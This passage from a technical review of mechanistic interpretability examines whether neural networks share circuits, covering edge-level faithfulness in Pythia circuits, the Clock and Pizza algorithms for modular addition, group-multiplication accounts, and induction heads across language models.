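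Bayat Makou and colleagues think the strict core weakens with size because larger models have more interchangeable routes. Each edge ACDC removes affects its next measurement, so a slight change in the input can decide which of several adequate routes survives. In support of this, they ranked all the edges by EAP-IG, the gradient-based method. Of the edges ACDC had kept in only one condition, 59% in the 70M model and 84% in the 1.4B model fell outside EAP-IG's selection of the same size. These are mostly marginal edges that ACDC could have kept or dropped.

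Uneven pruning may also contribute to the fall in overlap from 71.4% to 13.7%. At the chosen thresholds, the 1.4B circuit's outputs diverged from its full model's about twice as far as the 70M circuit's did from its own (a KL divergence of 0.50 against 0.24), and a more heavily pruned circuit has fewer components to share. Either way, the fall isn't evidence that larger models share less computation between rare and common words.

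Another of their measures rises with size, for an equally uninformative reason. They started from the strict core, added a band's own edges, and recorded how much the accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band's own prompts}}$$

This was 81% in the 70M model, 93% at 160M, 96% at 410M, 94% at 1B and 97% at 1.4B. The percentage rose because the gain itself grew from 12 points to 76, as the strict core it started from had become so weak. The difference between the two gains stayed at two or three percentage points throughout, so the rise is not evidence of saturation.

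The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gains match the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every edge outside the core. If so, the test largely repeats the test of whole circuits on other bands and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Scoring selected edges or whole components

The strict core also shows how much a faithfulness score can depend on whether the test is run at the level of edges or sources. Suppose a circuit includes a single edge from head A to head B. An edge-level test lets A's true output reach B and gives every other component a corrupted version. A source-level test lets A's true output reach everything downstream, since A is the source of at least one selected edge.

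| Model | Full circuit, edge level | Strict core, edge level | Strict core, source level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In the 1.4B model, the same set of edges scored 97.4% when tested at source level but 12.4% otherwise. The set appears nearly complete at source level only because that test restores many connections the algorithm discarded.

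According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components or source nodes. This is a valid test of which components matter, but it can't support a claim about a particular set of connections. The gap between source-level and edge-level scores widened from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest, so source-level scores could make circuits look equally faithful at every size while their selected edges explain less and less. They recommend using edge-level scores, running at least three extractions per condition, and keeping only the edges found in most extractions.

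### A correlation that disappears within each model

Within a single model, larger copying circuits did not tend to contain proportionally more shared structure. The correlation between the share of the model's edges that a circuit kept and the share of the circuit's edges that belonged to the strict core averaged 0.01. Across all 75 circuits the correlation was 0.96, which reflects differences between models.

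The pooled figure comes entirely from differences between models. The 70M circuits scored high on both measures and the 1.4B circuits scored low on both, so the points formed separate clusters along a line, but the measures were unrelated within each cluster. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues found it in 47 of 80 pairings of a structural measure with a performance measure.

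Any two quantities that both change with model size will correlate across models of different sizes, even if neither affects the other. The 75 circuits come from five models, so they provide only five data points on the effect of size, and those models differ in more than size. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so its graph has about 10,000 edges, compared with 81,000 for Pythia-410M. Its same-band overlap was also higher, which breaks the downward trend with parameter count. If we instead order the models by the share of edges their circuits kept, the overlap falls at every step. Parameter count may therefore be the wrong variable to plot overlap against, though five models are too few to settle it.

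### How many valid circuits one network can have

In very small networks, researchers can list every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every subnetwork on its own and found that 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly.

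They also looked for ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched its neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such readings each. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Méloux and colleagues describe the explanation as not identifiable, a term from statistics meaning that the usual criteria don't single out one answer.

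When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000. Some of this growth is expected because a wider network has vastly more subnetworks, and many of the valid ones probably differ only by a connection that does nothing. The number fell when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. That might suggest that language models, which perform many tasks, have fewer alternative circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are drastically simpler than language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

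GPT-2 small also has different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits by using gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, with a penalty for any edge that an earlier circuit already used. For indirect object identification, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each scored the correct name above the other name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes.

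Chen and colleagues distinguish these two circuits from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which take over only after other heads have been removed. Neither circuit works as a backup for the other. Removing either one from the intact model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly the rate of guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained.

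Their criterion is lenient, though, because it measures only which of two names gets the higher probability, not by how much. They also found a circuit that does the task with just three edges, too few to plausibly contain all the steps that Wang and colleagues traced. A search that optimises thousands of edges for one score may well assemble subgraphs that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't use in that form. The result is strong evidence that faithful circuits aren't unique, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small normally runs several separate mechanisms for the task.

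### One circuit from two mechanisms

Besides mistaking one mechanism for several, the risk discussed so far, researchers can mistake several mechanisms for one. This can happen because extraction methods usually average each edge's score over a whole dataset and return one circuit, even if the model handles different prompts in different ways.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where a prompt says which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks:

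| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit was faithful on both. It was mostly a combination of the two: 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know that the dataset was mixed would have seen a single faithful circuit. The same thing happened in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

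The same kind of variety may exist within a single task, where it is easier to overlook. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit extracted from prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

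Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so these counts mostly reflect one task. A one-way transfer may only mean that one circuit contains the other, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. Edge overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

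Merging circuits across prompts can hide a difference between models or create one. Two models might both have mechanisms A and B for a task but use them on different prompts. Their averaged circuits would look alike, although the models process many individual prompts differently. But if the dataset happened to contain mostly prompts that trigger A in one model and B in the other, the two circuits would look unrelated even though each model has both mechanisms.

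Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before extracting circuits. Their method scores every edge for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and extracts one circuit per cluster. It completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, it put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs. For the remaining 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. In all the within-task tests, the researchers had to specify the number of clusters.

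## Networks trained on modular and group arithmetic

A small network trained only to add two numbers is much easier to study than a language model, because researchers can run it on every possible input, read all its weights and compare it with solutions known from mathematics. In a language model, they can rarely rule out a second circuit that does the same job, because nobody knows the whole computation. Small networks should therefore be the best place to establish whether two networks work alike, but researchers have disagreed about this since 2023.

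### The Clock algorithm

The task is addition modulo $p$, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so 7 + 8 = 15 becomes 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer with just over 200,000 parameters on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes over them, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump known as grokking.

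They found this algorithm in the trained weights, which later researchers named the Clock:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. The network stores the point as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
2. Add the two angles with the identities $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and $\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.
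3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by comparing its own angle with the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

For 7 + 8 modulo 12 at frequency 1, each step on the circle is 30°. The number 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This is the point at 90°, which represents 3. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

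With larger $p$, a single circle separates the right answer from the best wrong one by very little. Modulo 113, the right answer scores 1 on any one circle and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so the scores for a wrong answer mostly cancel. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

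The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete for this field. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the information a head moves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when a transformer can't multiply in this way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some of them with ordinary attention. In the others, every attention weight was fixed at the same value, so the attention layer could only add its inputs.

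Both kinds of network learned to add perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. But in the network with fixed attention, they found a different second step, which starts by averaging the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers. Their average lies inside the circle, at half the sum of their angles. For example, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3 modulo 12, but their averages lie in opposite directions, at 225° and 45°. All pairs with the same answer have their averages on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza.

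The network then has to ignore which side of the centre the average is on. Doubling the angle does that, since 45° and 225° both become 90°, the position of 3. The MLP block can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. It can build an absolute value from two ReLUs, where a ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting score for answer $c$ is

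$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 7 + 8, the factor is 0.97 and the answer is still clear. For 9 + 3 modulo 12, the points are at 270° and 90°, and their average is at the centre. The factor is $\cos 90° = 0$, so all twelve answers score zero. The same happens for every pair of inputs six apart.

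Other frequencies only partly solve the problem on a 12-hour clock. At frequency 2, each step is 60°, so 9 and 3 both land at 180° and the signal has full strength. But the answers 0 and 6 also share a position, so they tie for the highest score. For the inputs 9 and 3, the signal is zero at every odd frequency, and the answers 0 and 6 tie at every even one.

When $p$ is odd, the factor is never exactly zero, because that would require the even number $2k(a-b)$ to equal an odd multiple of $p$, which is odd. With $p = 59$, the factor can still fall to 0.027, but a pair that is weak on one circle is usually stronger on another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the formula gives factors of 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13 on these circles, so the answer comes mainly from the first. The trained network's accuracy was 32.8%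 with only one circle kept and 91.4% with three.

The network also contained three additional circles, each of which worked well on the pairs that one of the main circles handled badly. Each additional circle has twice the frequency of its main circle. The network averages the two points on it and scores $c$ by $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ is the frequency of the main circle. For 9 + 3 modulo 12, this gives 1 to the answer 0 and −1 to the answer 6, which breaks the tie. With all six circles, the network was always right, though the additional three contributed little by the end of training.

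### Which training choices favoured which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart automatically. The first, distance irrelevance, is low when the logit of the right answer depends mainly on $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 in the example network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. The second, gradient symmetricity, is 1 when a small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the output, as it must if the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings. It was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

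They then trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. At a width of 128 (the length of the vectors in the residual stream), networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza network even with fully ordinary attention, though only after several tries. Two networks of different sizes trained the same way might therefore learn different algorithms, so it is risky to extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

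Most of the trained networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The criterion required the four largest components of the embeddings to be almost perfect cosine waves, so some networks counted as non-circular may have had slightly distorted circles. Still, the figures fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which cites Zhong and colleagues among others and calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" of networks trained on this task.

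The general approach extends beyond transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned modular addition from images. It found that the model combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### From addition to other groups

A few months before the Pizza result, Chughtai and colleagues had proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group, with the Clock as the special case for addition modulo $p$. It relies on representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix of the combined element $ab$. The algorithm has three steps:

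1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$.

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations by $wa$ and $wb$, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the Clock's score.

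The main test case was $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. It has six basic representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. One of the six has a single dimension and records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The others have four, five or six dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues trained the same one-hidden-layer network on $S_5$ from 50 seeds. The networks most often used two representations, typically the one-dimensional one and a particular four-dimensional one. Some used others and some used more than two, but none used the six-dimensional one.

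Networks of two architectures, trained on seven groups with four seeds each, all seemed to follow the same three steps. The transformers consistently used fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

How much the variation between seeds matters depends on the group. When $p$ is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other, so a circuit at frequency 14 is the same as one at frequency 35 with the numbers relabelled. If two networks each had five frequencies drawn at random from the 56 available modulo 113, they would share fewer than one on average, but they would hardly differ in how they add. The representations of $S_5$ differ in dimension and in what they can distinguish, and no relabelling turns one into another, so the variation matters more for $S_5$.

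### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the $S_5$ setup with 128 networks and came to a different conclusion about what the networks compute. They found no sign that the networks look up or multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional representation.

In their account, the network computes the answers to many simple questions about where each object ends up. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice. One such question is whether the card that starts in place 5 finishes in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some intermediate place, and the second shuffle moves a card from some intermediate place to place 1. The answer is yes only if these two intermediate places are the same.

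One neuron can compare the two intermediate places. It assigns −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five possible places for the first shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the second. The two values sum to zero only if the places match. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with all the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero only when the card goes from place 5 to place 1.

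There are 25 questions of this kind, such as whether the combined shuffle sends place 5 to place 1, and their answers together identify the shuffle. The shuffles that send place 5 to place 1 form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup (here, the shuffles that keep one particular place fixed). Other neurons use cosets of other subgroups.

Stander and colleagues tested this by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the neurons detect whether two values cancel. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, because every neuron then detected mismatches in both directions. The representation account doesn't predict that improvement. The coset account also explains most of the earlier evidence, because the number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share correlates with the trace that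 Chughtai and colleagues measured.

The number of circuits one counts depends on which account one uses. In some networks, neurons used the same subgroup across runs but were concentrated on different representations. Under the representation account these were different circuits, but Stander and colleagues describe their behaviour as identical.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) largely reconciled the two accounts, finding that each described part of the same structure. The matrices of the main four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ permute five evenly spaced vectors just as the group permutes five objects. Each neuron projects one of these vectors onto a fixed direction and therefore takes one of five values, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues had seen.

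Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network without checking every input. The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their $S_5$ networks, whereas the two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The remaining networks might work differently, or the proof method might be too imprecise for them. After three detailed studies of networks with one hidden layer, nobody had shown that all these networks use the same algorithm.

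### The December 2025 reply on Clocks and Pizzas

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza transformers implement the same algorithm. Before this paper, critics of universality could still point to the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for one task.

They build on McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, whose authors all worked on the later paper too. According to that earlier work, before the ReLU is applied, the value of a neuron in the first MLP layer is well approximated by

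$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs at one frequency, and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants that the neuron learned. If the two phases are equal, with common value $\phi$, the expression becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

If each neuron for a frequency has the same phase for both inputs, it depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. Together, these neurons' values over all inputs form a flat disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons preserve both angles separately, and their values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neurons of this form can't produce the Clock's representation, a circle that already encodes the summed angle.

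So the test was whether the phases match. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition modulo 59:

- transformers with fixed attention, which were supposed to learn the Pizza
- transformers with ordinary attention, which were supposed to learn the Clock
- MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings
- MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side.

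For each neuron, they found the pair of inputs that activated it most. Once the numbers are relabelled so that every neuron has the same frequency, a neuron with equal phases responds most when $a = b$.

In both kinds of transformer, most neurons were at or near that diagonal. The team compared the distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The two kinds of transformer differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed from the MLPs with side-by-side inputs by 0.17 to 0.21. In a second test, the team counted the holes in the shape formed by each group of neurons, using 100 seeds per model. At the first layer, the groups mostly formed discs in both kinds of transformer, while those in the MLPs with side-by-side inputs formed tori. At later layers, all of them tended towards circles.

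The most direct evidence comes from the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons for one frequency in each. The supposed Clock network had the same disc as the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

### Whether the counterexample survives

This removes most of the original contrast between the two kinds of transformer. Zhong and colleagues had presented dependence on $a-b$ as the feature that distinguishes the Pizza, but their own example of a Clock also has it. Nanda and colleagues' description may be less wrong than it seems, since they fitted the neurons after the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two cosines creates products of those cosines, which are the terms the Clock requires.

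The two kinds of transformer still differ. The difference between their phase distributions was small but statistically significant, and they differed much more clearly in gradient symmetricity, with a discrepancy of 0.78. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons contained terms that depend on the summed angle. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity that the network makes some use of. This suggests a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention does some of the multiplying and the MLP block does the rest.

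The 703 networks are also weaker evidence about the original experiments than such a large sample would usually be, because they were trained with a different optimiser, batch size and amount of regularisation. Zhong and colleagues' main finding was that such networks are sensitive to training choices. All the theory assumes circular embeddings, so it doesn't cover the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no such embeddings.

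The broader claim, that all four architectures use one class of shapes, holds only if the disc and the torus count as the same class. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group them because a linear projection turns a torus into a disc, but that projection discards information. On a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 are separate points on the torus, but the projection sends both to the centre of the disc, even though their answers are 0 and 10. Networks that use different shapes therefore struggle with different inputs, and a researcher who had studied only one kind would make wrong predictions about which inputs are hard for the other.

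They also propose that every architecture computes the same overall map from a torus to a circle. Any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly must compute this map in some form, so sharing it is little evidence that networks share the circuits in between. The result restores a form of weak universality and specifies more exactly what the networks share, but it does not weaken the case against strong universality.

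Researchers can sometimes show that two circuits match by choosing better coordinates, without using a more general description that loosens what counts as the same. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication modulo $p$ had found all the frequencies active at once, which looked like a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. When $p$ is prime, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which equals 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remained in the embeddings and the neurons grouped cleanly by frequency, which revealed that these networks use the same algorithm as networks trained on addition.

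## Induction heads and successor heads across language models

Researchers looking for shared circuits in language models began with single components. The best known is the induction head, which continues repeated text and depends on another head in an earlier layer.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit then works as follows:

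1. At "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and adds a record to the residual stream, in effect "Mrs came before me".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this record, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

This takes two layers because all the heads in a layer read the same vectors. Before the first layer runs, the vector at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. One layer has to add that information before a later layer can use it.

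Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do the task only if it grows with the length of the text. Their proof uses a text of alternating markers and bits, in which one marker is a question mark and the rest are zeros. The text ends with another question mark, so the right answer is the bit that followed the first one. In a one-layer model, what each bit contributes at the final position depends only on that bit, its position and the final token. It doesn't depend on where the first question mark was. The combined contributions therefore have to preserve every bit, since any of them could be the answer. For a text of $n$ tokens, this requires

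$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\geq\; c\,n$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width of the vectors, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $c$ a constant. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the first broad claim that induction heads recur across language models. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They classed a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that should come next (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

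Induction heads formed in every ordinary model with at least two layers, but not in one-layer models. They appeared abruptly, after about 1 to 3 billion training tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the larger ones. During the same period, the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

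Side effects that one would expect from this circuit also appeared. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The model's loss on "Potter" rose during the window because it now predicted another "Dursley".

For causal evidence, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token. This gives a single layer the record that normally takes an earlier head to write. One-layer models with this change now showed the jump in context use, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The researchers also ablated individual heads, but only in small models. They graded their own evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning:

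| Models | Size | Heads ablated | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1 to 6 layers | Yes | Strong, causal |
| With MLP blocks | 1 to 6 layers | Yes | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale | 13 million to 13 billion parameters | No | Medium, correlational |

For the full-scale models, the evidence is mostly that two changes happened at the same time, as observed in about 15 snapshots per model. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that other mechanisms that need two layers might form during the same period, and that larger models have more heads available for them. They also trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

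Predictions improved by nearly the same amount between the 50th and 500th tokens in a two-layer model and in a 13-billion-parameter one. This apparent plateau isn't evidence that the mechanism stops changing with size, because the measure excludes the first ten tokens, where larger models gain most of their advantage.

### What later studies confirmed

Recent studies have continued to find induction heads in different models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction scores were similar at all sizes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a head in Gemma 2 2B with an induction score of 0.94. Its method ranked this head third of 208 without using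 the induction score. By another measure, the head was among the least active on ordinary text, as are induction heads in GPT-2.

The timing turned out to depend on the training recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts per training update ($B$) and the number of tokens per text ($C$). The number of training tokens at which induction heads began to form was close to

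$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With texts of 1,024 tokens, for example, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million tokens with batches of 16 texts and about 407 million with batches of 512. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size was the only predictor without a significant effect. When the texts had 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. So if two models develop these heads at the same point in training, the simplest explanation is that they had similar batch sizes and context lengths. The shared timing is weak evidence of how similar their circuits are.

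The claim that induction heads do most in-context learning has held up less well, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in a model's loss as it reads further into a text, while many other researchers use it for few-shot learning, where the model infers a task from examples in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Few heads were both, but function-vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores, so earlier ablations of induction heads had also removed some function-vector heads.

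In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it much more. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating the two types had similar effects. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for how much loss falls over the course of a text, but the difference shrank as models grew.

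Yin and Steinhardt consider this evidence against strong universality. A type of head can be present at every size while its importance changes, so researchers can't tell whether a large model relies on it just by finding it in a small one. A head's type can also change during training. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that later fell.

Induction heads remain essential in some newer models for tasks that require reading patterns from the context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, on synthetic token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

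How much a model relies on these heads also varies with how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a baseline with models that gained layers during training or ran some layers more than once. Removing larger fractions of the induction heads hurt these models more than it hurt the baseline. In all three kinds of model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks.

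### Different heads that pass the same test

These comparisons depend on a rule for deciding which heads count. Yin and Steinhardt took the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each model, which is one head in Pythia-70M and about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. This rule would find "induction heads" even in an untrained model, so the evidence that these heads recur across models comes from their scores, not their number. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) instead kept the heads ranked above the point where scores level off, but always excluded heads scoring below 0.1 and included those above 0.3.

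Researchers also disagree about whether to test copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone, citing a finding by Bansal and colleagues that copying ability is spread over nearly all heads. But *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that a prefix-matching score was worse than a score for the whole head at identifying the training examples that promote induction in Pythia. Olsson and colleagues had already seen the problem in their full-scale models with more than 16 layers, where a few heads attended to the right token and then lowered its logit.

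Even heads that pass both tests can do different things on other text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also translated between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in an earlier sentence. Another was tested on lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template as the current one.

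Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated two kinds of copying in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token induction heads copy the next token. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word made of several tokens and copy its meaning. The two rankings had little overlap, and ablation had different effects:

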